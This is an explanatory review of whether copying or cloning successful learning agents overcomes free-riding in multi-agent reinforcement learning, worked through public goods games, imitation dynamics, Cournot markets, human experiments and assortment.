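# Policy inheritance and cloning in multi-agent learning: can copying successful agents overcome free-riding?

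## Free-riding and policy copying among learning agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots, cars in a traffic simulation or figures on a grid, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. When each agent has its own reward, some may learn to free-ride, taking a share of what others produce without helping to produce it. One possible response is policy copying, in which an agent takes over what another has already learned instead of learning everything from its own rewards. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this kind of copying restored cooperation in a simulated farming society that free-riders had undermined. Agents in this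 society can forage for wild plants or farm a domesticated plant by watering and weeding it, and an agent free-rides if it eats the crops without doing any of this work.

### Learning from one's own rewards

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, so anyone with access to the network's weights can copy it exactly. Reinforcement learning adjusts those weights by trial and error. The agent tries actions, and those followed by high rewards become more likely.

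*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the usual learning objective as the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 8% of its value; at γ = 0.999, it keeps about 95%. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the process ends after any given step. The book treats γ as part of the learning problem, not as a parameter for tuning the algorithm. This matters for cooperation because working for a common good usually means giving up reward now for a later benefit. An agent with a low γ may decline such work even if it would receive the entire benefit itself, and this short-sightedness can look much like free-riding to an observer.

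Independent learning is the simplest way to extend this to many agents. Each agent improves its own policy from its own rewards, without access to the others' policies or experience, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so that environment keeps changing. Suppose one agent learns that walking to a field at harvest time yields grain, which is true only while a second agent waters the field. If the second agent stops, the same walk yields nothing, although the rules of the simulation have not changed. Albrecht and colleagues formalize this by averaging the probabilities of what follows an agent's action over everything the other agents might do, weighted by their current policies. Every update by the others shifts that average. This problem is called non-stationarity, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a main weakness of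 independent learning, which is still used because it is simple and can handle large numbers of agents.

Non-stationarity does not by itself produce free-riding. Albrecht and colleagues trained two independent learners on an 11-by-11 grid with two items, one of which the agents could collect only together. The learners reached the best joint plan of 13 steps and improved faster than a central controller choosing for both, since each learner had 6 actions to explore and the controller had 36 combinations. But neither agent could free-ride on the shared item, because each earned a third of a point for helping to collect it and would have earned nothing from it by staying away.

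### A public goods game for five players

Free-riding requires a social dilemma, a reward structure in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all are worse off if none cooperates. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) give free-riding on public goods and overuse of a common resource as leading examples, and judge that training each agent on its own rewards is unlikely to produce good outcomes in such settings.

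The usual model of free-riding is the public goods game. Suppose five players can each contribute 1 or nothing to a pool. The game triples the pool and splits it equally among all five, including those who contributed nothing. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a player's general payoff as r/n times the sum of all contributions, minus the player's own contribution, where n is the number of players and r is the multiplier. Here r/n is 3/5, or 0.6, so if k players contribute, each contributor nets 0.6k − 1 and each free-rider nets 0.6k.

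| Contributors | Each contributor nets | Each free-rider nets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all five players contribute, each nets 2. If one then stops contributing, it gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. If none contributes, all get 0. A player that withholds its contribution keeps 1 and loses only 0.6, its share of the tripled amount, so it gains 0.4 whatever the other four do, while the group loses 2. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, the range that *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* also assumes. Below that range, contributing reduces the group's total, and above it, contributors get back more than they put in.

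A player gains 0.4 by switching from contributing to free-riding. But in every row where both occur, a free-rider earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group, because both receive the same share and only one of them has contributed. An independent learner sees only its own rewards, so it responds to the 0.4, while an agent that copies the group-mate with the highest payoff responds to the difference of 1. If the multiplier is raised to 6, the dilemma disappears, because each contribution returns 1.2 to the player who made it. Yet a free-rider still earns 1 more than the contributors in its group, so copying within the group would continue to spread free-riding even though independent learners would gain by contributing.

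In a single round of the original game, contributing nothing is always the best choice. Over many rounds with the same partners, it may not be, because the others' contributions can depend on what a player did earlier, so withholding now can reduce its later rewards. The results for independent learners are mixed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports that simultaneous adaptation often drives them to mutual defection, where nobody cooperates, unless someone changes the rewards or incentives. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes the same outcome for pairs of learners that follow the gradient of their own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of the public goods game. However, Zheng and colleagues review work in which two players using another algorithm, Q-learning, do come to cooperate,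 provided that they retain past experience and give future rewards a high weight. A comparison of copying with independent learning therefore has to measure how much independent learners cooperate in the system at hand, rather than assume that they don't.

### Ways of copying a policy

Copying a policy means giving one agent all or part of the decision rule that another has learned. An agent that imitates one contribution gives up 1 unit once, whereas an agent that receives a contributor's policy also takes on the conditions under which it contributes, its responses to free-riders, and anything else training has encoded in the weights.

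In policy inheritance, or cloning, a new agent starts with a copy of its parent's policy, and the parent stays in the population. The farming simulation works this way.

A living agent's policy can also be replaced by another agent's. Ellowitz (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Policy Sharing*, called this policy assimilation and found that agents with it settled sooner and on better behaviour. But all of those agents were optimising the same task, so the result is little evidence about cases where one agent's gain depends on another's sacrifice. *Cooperation and Competition* (2022), a study of flocking, ranks the agents by fitness and lets a low-ranked "junior" replace its policy with that of a high-ranked "senior", a step termed inheriting. The probability of this is 1 minus the junior's fitness divided by the seniors' average. A junior at half that average has a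 50% chance of losing its policy in each round, and a 97% chance of losing it within five such rounds.

If a five-player game starts with four contributors and one free-rider, the effect of copying the free-rider once depends on whether the copy replaces a player or joins the group. Under replacement, one contributor disappears, and the remaining three net 0.8 each while the two free-riders net 1.8 each. Under inheritance, all four contributors remain, but six players now split the pool, so contributors net 1 each and free-riders net 2. If the multiplier stays at 3, the larger group also strengthens the incentive to free-ride, since a contribution returns only 0.5 to the player who made it, down from 0.6. Because cloning increases the group's size, a designer has to know how the benefits scale with the number of players.

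With parameter sharing, all agents run one common network, so an update from one agent's experience changes every agent's policy without a separate copying step. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) says that this method improves cooperation and speeds up learning, but can prevent agents from taking distinct roles. A common remedy is to feed each agent's identity into the network. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), simulated cars share a network that receives each car's index number along with the traffic data, so the same weights can produce different actions.

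Without such an index, five agents that share a network, observe the same thing and choose deterministically must all contribute or all withhold, so a lone free-rider cannot arise. The outcome depends on whose reward the training credits to each choice. If it credits only the agent's own reward, contributing 1 returns 0.6, and training pushes the shared network towards withholding. If it credits the group's total reward, contributing 1 returns 3, and training pushes the network towards contributing.

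The loosest form of copying is learning by watching. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and Piot, 2017) defines observational learning as learning that occurs through observing, retaining and possibly imitating another agent's behaviour. No weights pass between the agents, so the observer has to rebuild the policy from what it sees. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary reinforcement learners mostly gain nothing from having experts in view, and traced the failure to the learning rule. A standard update scales each adjustment by the reward that followed. If a novice sees an expert open a door that leads to the goal, but earns no reward itself in that episode, the adjustment is zero and the novice learns nothing from the demonstration.

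Ndousse and colleagues added a second training task, predicting what the agent will see next, and in their environments this was enough for novices to learn from the experts and even outperform them. But *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that in its newer environment, having an expert present brought no discernible improvement, with or without an extra task of this type. Behavioural cloning trains a network on records of an expert's observations and actions until the network reproduces them, so despite its name, it is closer to watching an expert than to inheriting its policy.

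The phrase "social learning" covers several of these processes, so anyone comparing claims has to check which one an author means. Hamon and colleagues use it for inheritance at birth. Ndousse and colleagues use it for learning from visible behaviour with no shared parameters, which excludes inheritance. Zheng and colleagues use it for imitation in evolutionary game theory, in which a player compares payoffs with its neighbours and adopts the strategy of a more successful one. Evidence about one of these processes does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a finding that novices learn little from watching experts is not evidence about whether copying weights would spread free-riding.

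### Why copying might make matters worse

Any copying scheme needs a rule for whom to copy. Under success-based copying, agents with higher rewards pass on their policies more often. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* compares this to natural selection, and random copying to genetic drift. The standard equation for success-based copying is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage.

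In a social dilemma, free-riders earn more than contributors in the same group. When four contributors earn 1.4 each, a free-rider in their group earns 2.4. If one contributor copies the free-rider, payoffs fall to 0.8 for contributors and 1.8 for free-riders. The copier gains only 0.4, although the gap between the two policies was 1, and the three remaining contributors lose 0.6 each. The gap is still 1, so the copying continues down the table until everyone earns 0, even though each copier correctly identified a policy that was earning more than its own.

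*Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* concludes that imitating selfish individuals may not establish cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* reports that a population of selfish individual learners with different learning rates can escape mutual defection in a setting where an imitation dynamic fails to.

An experiment with people supports the same conclusion. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) first sorted subjects by whether they asked what the majority did or who had earned the most. A month later, the subjects played a 20-round social dilemma in groups of five. Cooperation in the first round was nearly the same, at 36% among the majority-watchers and 35% among the success-watchers. Over all rounds, however, the eight groups of success-watchers cooperated significantly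 less than the sixteen groups of majority-watchers, and a simulation with simplified versions of the two learning rules reproduced the difference. Subjects could observe only their four group-mates, and they copied choices, not trained networks. The experiment is good evidence about success-based copying within a small group but weaker evidence about copying on a larger scale.

When agents are compared across groups, contributors can earn more on average than free-riders. In an example with three groups of five, one group has only contributors, one has only free-riders, and one has four contributors and one free-rider. Contributors average about 1.73 over the three groups and free-riders average 0.4, so a rule that compares the averages spreads contribution. With the same payoffs, a rule that copies the single highest earner picks the free-rider in the mixed group, who earns 2.4. Whether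 copying successful agents can overcome free-riding therefore depends on how the agents are distributed among groups and on which agents' success the copying rule compares.

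## Predicting what spreads when anyone can copy anyone

A designer can often predict which policies a copying rule will spread before running the full simulation. To do this, the designer must know each policy's payoff at every possible mix of policies, and the probability that one agent copies another given the difference in their payoffs. The calculation is simplest for a large, well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet and to copy every other. Few real systems are well mixed, but the result is a useful baseline. If cooperation does better than the baseline, something else is helping it, such as assortment, which means that cooperators interact with one another more often than they would by chance.

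### From pairwise comparison to the replicator equation

In pairwise comparison, an agent occasionally picks another agent at random, compares their payoffs and either takes over the other's policy or keeps its own. The Fermi rule, which Zheng and colleagues list among the common ways to model imitation, sets the probability of copying at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))),

where π is a payoff and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs, which amounts to neutral copying, a control condition in which agents copy at random. At β = 1, an agent that earns 0.4 less than the other copies it with a probability of 60%, and an agent that earns 0.4 more still copies with a probability of 40%. At β = 10 those figures become 98% and 2%.

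Let x be the contributors' share of the population, and suppose each agent gets one chance to copy per round. In a fraction x(1 − x) of these chances, a free-rider is considering a contributor's policy, and in an equal fraction a contributor is considering a free-rider's. The contributors' share therefore changes by x(1 − x) times the difference between the two copying probabilities. If Δ is the contributors' payoff minus the free-riders' payoff, the Fermi rule makes that difference tanh(βΔ/2), so

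dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2).

When βΔ is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2. Measuring time in units of 2/β rounds then removes the constant and leaves dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. Since contributors earn (1 − x)Δ more than the population average, this is the same as

dx/dt = x(π_contributor − π_average),

which is the replicator equation.

The derivation assumes a population large enough for chance events to average out. With twenty agents, a few lucky copies can spread either policy widely. It also assumes that agents compare payoffs averaged over many groups. If they compare the results of a single round, the random choice of partners adds noise to the comparison. This noise hardly matters when β is small, because the Fermi rule is then almost linear, but it usually weakens selection when β is large.

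### The five-player game

If groups in the five-player game form at random, a player's four partners include 4x contributors on average. A free-rider collects 0.6 from each of them, or 2.4x in all. A contributor earns the same 2.4x, gets back 0.6 from its own contribution and pays 1, which leaves 2.4x − 0.4. Free-riders earn 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 more at every mix, so

dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x).

Under this equation, the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x), falls by 0.4 per time unit. When the share of contributors drops from 90% to 50%, the odds fall from 9 down to 1, which takes ln 9 / 0.4, or about 5.5 time units. Another 5.5 units bring the share down to 10%. At β = 1 a time unit is two rounds, so the drop from 90% to 50% takes about 11 rounds, and at β = 0.1 it takes about 110. At β = 10 the small-difference approximation no longer holds, but the tanh version of the equation gives about 2.3 rounds.

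The population's average payoff is 2x, so it falls from 1.8 to 1.0 as the share of contributors falls from 90% to 50%. Each free-rider's payoff also falls, from 2.16 to 1.2, but free-riders still earn 0.4 more than contributors, so agents keep copying them.

Free-riders earn 1 more than contributors within a single group, but their lead shrinks to 0.4 when agents compare payoffs across a large population, because each contributor gets back 0.6 from its own contribution. An independent learner also gains 0.4 by withholding its contribution, so copying successful agents in a large, well-mixed population favours the same behaviour as independent learning. Such copying does not resolve the dilemma, but it avoids the extra push towards free-riding that comes from comparing group-mates.

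The prediction changes if contributors earn more than free-riders at some population mixes. Suppose each group plays ten rounds, and the cooperative policy is to contribute in the first round and afterwards only if all four partners contributed in the previous round. Five agents with this policy earn 2 each per round. If the group includes any free-riders, contributions stop after the first round. When conditional contributors make up a share x of the population, their expected total over the ten rounds is 2.4x − 0.4 + 18x⁴, because all four partners share their policy with probability x⁴ and the nine remaining rounds are then worth 18. Free-riders still earn 2.4x, so conditional contributors earn 18x⁴ − 0.4 more, which is positive when x is above about 39%. Copying therefore spreads the conditional policy to everyone from a starting share of 50%, but eliminates the policy from a starting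 share of 30%.

That result covers only those two policies. A third policy, which matches the conditional one for nine rounds and withholds in the tenth, would also spread, because an agent using it alongside four conditional contributors earns 20.4, while each agent earns 20 when all five use the conditional policy. Copying can't create this third policy because it only passes on policies that some agent already has, but agents that also learn from their own rewards may discover it.

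The payoffs of neural network policies rarely have a formula, but a designer can measure them by turning off learning and copying, running the environment with different shares of contributors (say 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), and recording what each policy earns. If free-riders earn more at every share, copying successful agents in a well-mixed population will spread free-riding. If free-riders earn more at some shares and contributors earn more at others, the outcome depends on the starting share.

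### Copying above a threshold

Under pairwise comparison, copying depends on the difference between agents' payoffs. Under a threshold rule, an agent reproduces once its own payoff reaches a fixed level, whatever the others earn. In a group with four contributors and one free-rider, the contributors earn 1.4 each and the free-rider earns 2.4. With a threshold of 1, all five reproduce, so the contributors' share stays at 80%. If the threshold is 2, only the free-rider reproduces, and one extra copy of it lowers the contributors' share to 67%.

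The same calculation for a well-mixed population uses the average payoffs of 2.4x and 2.4x − 0.4. Which agents reproduce depends on the share of contributors:

| Threshold | Both types reproduce | Only free-riders reproduce | Neither type reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 58% contributors | 42% to 58% | Below 42% |
| 2 | At no mix | 83% to just under 100% | Below 83% |

With a threshold of 1, a population that starts at 90% contributors can stay near that level, whereas pairwise comparison would bring it down to 50%. Free-riders still have some advantage if the threshold applies to the payoff from a single group. At 90% contributors, a contributor reaches the threshold in 94.8% of random groups and a free-rider in 99.6%. If each successful agent makes one copy, the contributors' share falls from 90% to about 89.8%.

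A low threshold can therefore protect contributors from most of the pressure against them, but no threshold favours them in this one-round game. A free-rider always earns more than a contributor with the same partners, so it passes any threshold that the contributor passes. If contributors spread under a threshold rule, something else must explain it, such as who meets whom or how the agents learn between copies.

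When the threshold is on accumulated reward instead, agents with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Suppose an agent has to collect 12 units before it can reproduce. A free-rider earning 2.4 per round takes five rounds, and a cooperator earning 1.4 takes nine. Both types reproduce, but free-riders do so more often.

A cap on the population can also change what a copying rule selects for. Twenty groups, each with four contributors and one free-rider, contain 80 contributors and 20 free-riders. If each agent has offspring at a rate of one tenth of its payoff, the next generation has 91.2 contributors and 24.8 free-riders on average. The contributors' share falls from 80% to 78.6%, but their number rises. If random removals then bring the population down to a cap of 100, about 78.6 contributors and 21.4 free-riders remain, so the number of contributors falls too.

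Which agents die matters as much as which reproduce. Suppose a population has 80 contributors and 20 free-riders, and a low threshold lets every agent make one copy, giving 160 contributors and 40 free-riders. If a cap then removes 100 agents at random, the population returns to 80 and 20 on average. If it instead removes the 100 lowest earners, counting each newborn at its parent's payoff, it removes only contributors, leaving 60 contributors and 40 free-riders. This cap selects agents by relative payoff even though the reproduction rule does not. A cap that only blocks births leaves the mix unchanged until an agent dies. When parents stay in the population, as in the farming simulation, a claim about cloning is hard to judge without knowing the rule for deaths.

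### Imitating the best performer

A small group of agents who compare their earnings can end up competing harder than self-interest would lead them to. The standard example is the Cournot market from economics, in which several firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that if firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous period, with occasional mistakes, they end up in the long run at the output of perfect competition. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, trace this to relative advantage, since a firm at the competitive output earns more than any firm at a different output, even when it earns less than it did before switching to that output.

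Suppose two firms face a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither can raise its own profit by changing its output alone. If one firm raises its output to 35, the price falls to 35. That firm's profit drops from 900 to 875, but its rival's drops to 750. If the rival imitates the best performer, it also produces 35, and both earn 700.

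| Both firms produce | Each earns | One firm moves to | Mover earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | 35 | 875 | 750 |
| 35 | 700 | 40 | 600 | 525 |
| 40 | 400 | 45 | 225 | 200 |
| 45 | 0 | 50 | −250 | −225 |

Both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that sells more earns more as long as that price exceeds the unit cost. Imitators therefore follow each increase until they produce 45 units each, where price equals cost and profit is zero. If one firm then increases its output to 50, it loses more than its rival, so nobody copies it. If it instead cuts its output to 40, it earns 200 and its rival earns 225, so nobody copies that either. In general, one mistake is enough to move a population of imitators to the competitive output, but as Ding and colleagues show, it takes more than one to move them away from it.

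If each firm instead chose the most profitable reply to its rival's last output, each would settle at 30 units and a profit of 900. The firms earn less here by copying than by adjusting independently, although customers gain from the lower price.

The public goods game has the same feature when the population is small. If N agents form random groups of five, free-riders earn on average 0.4 + 2.4/(N − 1) more than contributors. The second term arises because a contributor cannot be its own partner, so it meets slightly fewer contributors than a free-rider does. The gap is 1 with five agents, 0.5 with 25, and about 0.42 with 100. With a multiplier of 6, which removes the dilemma, the gap becomes 4.8/(N − 1) − 0.2, so population size determines which strategy earns more. Free-riders still earn slightly more with 20 agents, so success-based copying spreads free-riding, but contributors earn more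 with 30.

An agent that imitates success can also be hard to beat while earning very little. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies two-player games in which an imitator copies its opponent's last action whenever that action earned strictly more. In the game of chicken, both players earn 3 if they swerve and 0 if they go straight. If only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 4. An opponent that keeps going straight against an imitator that starts by swerving gets ahead by 3 in the first round. The imitator then goes straight too, and both earn nothing from then on. The opponent would have earned a higher total by swerving, because both players would then have earned 3 in every round.

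The proof covers an opponent that knows the imitator's rule and plans indefinitely far ahead. Such an opponent can keep gaining on an imitator only if the game contains a cycle like that of rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to some other action. The opponent's total lead stays limited in public goods games and Cournot duopolies, among other games. The idea came from an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against several computer programs. On average, they easily beat every program except the one that imitated the best performer. Imitation would therefore do well in a tournament that scores agents relative to their opponents, even in a market where imitators drive each other's profits to zero.

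A best responder is a firm that chooses the most profitable output given what the other firms last produced. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Schipper that imitators earn strictly more in the long run than best responders in the same market, provided each firm's rule is fixed. In the two-firm example, if an imitator is already producing 45 units, the best responder produces 22.5. At the resulting price of 32.5, the imitator earns 1,012.50 and the best responder earns 506.25. Neither then changes its output, because the imitator sees nothing better to copy and the best responder cannot improve on its reply.

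Schipper conjectured that imitation would take over if firms could also switch rules according to past performance, but Ding and colleagues found that it need not. In their model, a firm can adopt only a rule that some firm already uses, and there is always some chance that it adopts the rule of the firm with the highest average profit. All firms end up using the same rule, which can be either imitation or best response. If mistakes in choosing a rule are rarer than mistakes in choosing an output, in the long run the firms are either all best responders producing the Nash output or all imitators producing the competitive output. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle on a range of other outputs.

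Best response can return because firms compare profits averaged over several periods. Suppose both firms have imitated at 45 units for nine periods, earning nothing, and one switches to best response by mistake. It cuts its output to 22.5 and earns 506.25. Its rival earns 1,012.50 that period but averages only 101.25 over all ten. The firm that switched has the higher average since adopting its rule, so its rival may copy it, and once both firms use best response they move to 30 units and earn 900 each. These results describe where the market spends its time as mistakes become vanishingly rare, not how long a particular simulation would take to get there. But they show that copying a rule for choosing output can lead to a different outcome from copying the output itself.

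### What people do when they can see who earns most

*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) tested whether information about others raises or lowers contributions. In each round of a public goods game, players could contribute 0 to 20 monetary units. As a baseline, 288 players received no information between rounds. Other treatments showed players different kinds of information. Each treatment about effects within the group had 48 players, and each of the eight social-learning treatments had 24.

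Information about others never increased contributions and usually reduced them. By the final round, the median contribution had fallen below 3 units in every treatment with information, and it reached 0 in five of the eight social-learning treatments. Contributions were lowest when players could observe how successful individuals behaved. Players preferred copying those individuals, who contributed less, to copying common behavior.

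The same experiment also showed that behaviour can look like conformity when no one is imitating, which makes imitation hard to measure. Among the 288 players without information about others' contributions, those who had contributed less than their group-mates tended to contribute more in the next round, and those who had contributed more tended to cut back. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West attribute this to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones.

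The experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, in which groups of success-watchers cooperated less than groups of majority-watchers, partly supports the shape of the Fermi rule. Subjects became more likely to switch as the payoff of the opposite choice rose relative to their own, and the effect was equally strong whether they had cooperated or defected. But they tended to keep their own choice when the difference was small, whereas the Fermi rule gives a one-half probability of switching when payoffs are equal. A model of people would need to include this inertia.

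Contributions can fall even when players cannot copy whoever earns the most, so a decline alone is not evidence of copying. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 participants into groups of four for nine rounds and never showed anyone a group-mate's earnings, so nobody could tell which player was most successful. Among participants who saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the maximum. Among those who saw only their group-mates' contributions, they fell from 47% to 29%, and the rate of decline did not differ significantly from that in groups given no information. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most participants start out confused about the payoffs and learn from their own results that contributing costs them money.

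The main rival explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people contribute willingly as long as others do and stop when they meet free-riders. Burton-Chellew and Guérin report some direct evidence against it. Before the main game, 82% of their participants contributed something in a round with computer players, where the money benefited nobody else. In the main game, contributions also fell faster when participants saw their own earnings as well as their group-mates' contributions, although anyone who understood the game could have worked out those earnings.

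How quickly people learn from their own payoffs depends on the game. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured a player's influence as the share of its possible payoff range that its own choice controls. If each unit contributed returns m to every player and the group has n members, influence is (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(n − 1)) for m below 1. In the five-player game, where m is 0.6, this is 0.4/2.8, or about 14%. The partners' choices control the other 86%, so a player who contributes more can easily see its payoff rise because someone else also contributed more.

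They tested this with a "black box" game. Players put virtual coins into a box and saw what came back, without knowing that the box connected them to other players in a public goods game. Contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds with 43% influence, but ended at just over 50% with 11% or 12% influence. A follow-up, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022), replaced the hidden partners with computers that contributed at random and found no significant difference in learning. It also extended the two harder games to 40 rounds, and average contributions dropped to 6.2 and 5.4 coins out of 20, so people were learning, but slowly.

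Group-mates' payoffs give a much clearer signal. Within one group and one round, higher contributions always go with lower earnings, so the correlation is exactly −1. Across 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants, Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster when players could see what their group-mates earned, and in those games, players' influence over their own payoffs mattered less. These were comparisons between published experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but they suggest how copying could speed up free-riding among artificial agents. An independent learner has to detect the 0.4 gain from free-riding in a noisy reward, while an agent that compares itself with its group-mates sees free-riders earn 1 more than contributors in every round.

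Other researchers dispute that learning explains most of the decline. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players limited information, and found that simple learning could not produce the contribution pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. It concluded that cooperation and its decay do not result purely from confusion and learning.

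Estimates of how many people are confused depend on how researchers measure confusion. In a 2024 exchange, one team made subjects pass a quiz about the incentives before they could play, and counted only 2.5% to 4% as misunderstanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74% of the subjects in that team's second study gave the wrong answer to an earlier comprehension question, even though they passed the quiz. Subjects' contributions also rose over time when they played with computers, which Strømland and colleagues read as a further sign of confusion.

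The size of the copying effect is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices and up to 38% of strategy changes were unexplained. They also cite recent experiments in which people often copied what others did without regard to what others earned. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) found that people do copy higher earners, but that this affected cooperation little compared with their general willingness to cooperate. Its simulation indicated that selection could reduce this willingness over time. Short experiments, including tests of artificial agents, may end before the decline is visible. Under the Fermi rule with weak selection (β = 0.1), for example, the share of contributors would fall only from 90% to about 86% in 20 rounds, even though free-riding would eventually take over.

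## Arranging who meets and who copies whom

In a large, well-mixed population playing the five-player game, free-riders and contributors meet contributors equally often. Free-riders therefore still earn 0.4 more than contributors, and copying successful agents spreads free-riding. If contributors mostly meet other contributors, the same copying rule can spread contribution instead.

### Hamilton's rule and assortment

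Suppose each of a player's four group-mates is of the player's own type with probability m, and otherwise comes at random from the population. If contributors make up a share x of the population, a contributor has 4m + 4(1 − m)x contributing partners on average, and a free-rider has 4(1 − m)x. The contributor therefore has 4m more of them, each worth 0.6, and its payoff minus the free-rider's is

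Δ = −0.4 + 2.4m.

This is positive when m exceeds 1/6, the point at which a contributor has, on average, only about 0.67 more contributing partners than a free-rider. Above that threshold, contribution spreads from any starting share because x drops out. At m = 0.25, contributors lead by 0.2, and their share rises from 10% to 50% in about 11 time units under the replicator equation. At m = 0.1, free-riders still lead by 0.16 and take over, though more slowly than they would without assortment.

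This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping spreads if c < bR, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness, the probability that they share the gene by descent. In the five-player game, contributing lowers the contributor's payoff by a net 0.4 and raises the others' payoffs by 2.4 in total, so R must exceed 1/6. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* gives the general form for linear public goods games, assuming that all offspring disperse and compete with the whole population.

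Shared ancestry is only one way to meet the condition. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) quotes a version of the condition by Fletcher and Doebeli in which R is the probability that a cooperator receives help minus the probability that a defector does. A matchmaker that pairs agents by their past behaviour could produce the same difference among unrelated agents.

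Anyone with a record of who contributed in which group can measure assortment. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) examines a statistic called F_ST, the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups rather than within them. In the five-player game, contributors earn 3F_ST − 1 more than free-riders, so contribution spreads when F_ST exceeds one third. Random groups of five have an F_ST of about one fifth, because chance makes some groups more cooperative than others, so contributors earn about 0.4 less than free-riders, as before. In the earlier example of three groups, with five, four and no contributors, F_ST is 0.78, so contributors earn 1.33 more.

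F_ST is a less reliable guide when a behaviour's payoff depends on how many group-mates do it. Beheim and Bell find that in some of these games a higher F_ST works against the behaviour that benefits the group. For example, if a group does best with some agents watering and others standing guard, sorting them into groups of waterers and groups of guards leaves everyone worse off.

Assortment also doesn't help contributors if agents copy only their group-mates, because free-riders still earn more than the contributors in their own group. A designer therefore has to decide separately whom agents meet and whom they can copy.

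### How cloning sorts agents into groups

Cloning creates assortment when clones stay with their parents. Suppose a few founders, chosen at random from a large population, each start a family of clones, and together the families make up a group of five. Then m is the chance that two members of the group have the same founder.

| Founders | Family sizes | m | Contributor's payoff minus free-rider's |
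|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 0.4 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.40 |

When groups have three founders or fewer, copying successful agents across the population spreads contribution, but enough mixing between groups undoes this. If a random outsider replaces each member with probability q, two relatives both remain with probability (1 − q)². Groups with two founders fall below the threshold when q passes about 35%, and groups with three founders when it passes about 9%. Placing newborns at random removes the assortment altogether, because a clone is then no more likely to live near its parent than near anyone else.

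Movement between groups may do less damage when policies are conditional. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2013) uses a model that allows more complex group interactions, and finds that conditional altruism can spread at realistic levels of migration even when it starts out rare. The paper attributes the belief that even modest migration is a serious obstacle to research that studied mostly pairs and linear public goods games.

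Agents that can recognise their relatives can also direct help to them. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), each newborn inherits its parent's network weights and visible colour, both with small random changes. Agents could in principle use colour as a sign of shared ancestry, but a free-rider whose colour drifted towards the contributors' would attract their help too.

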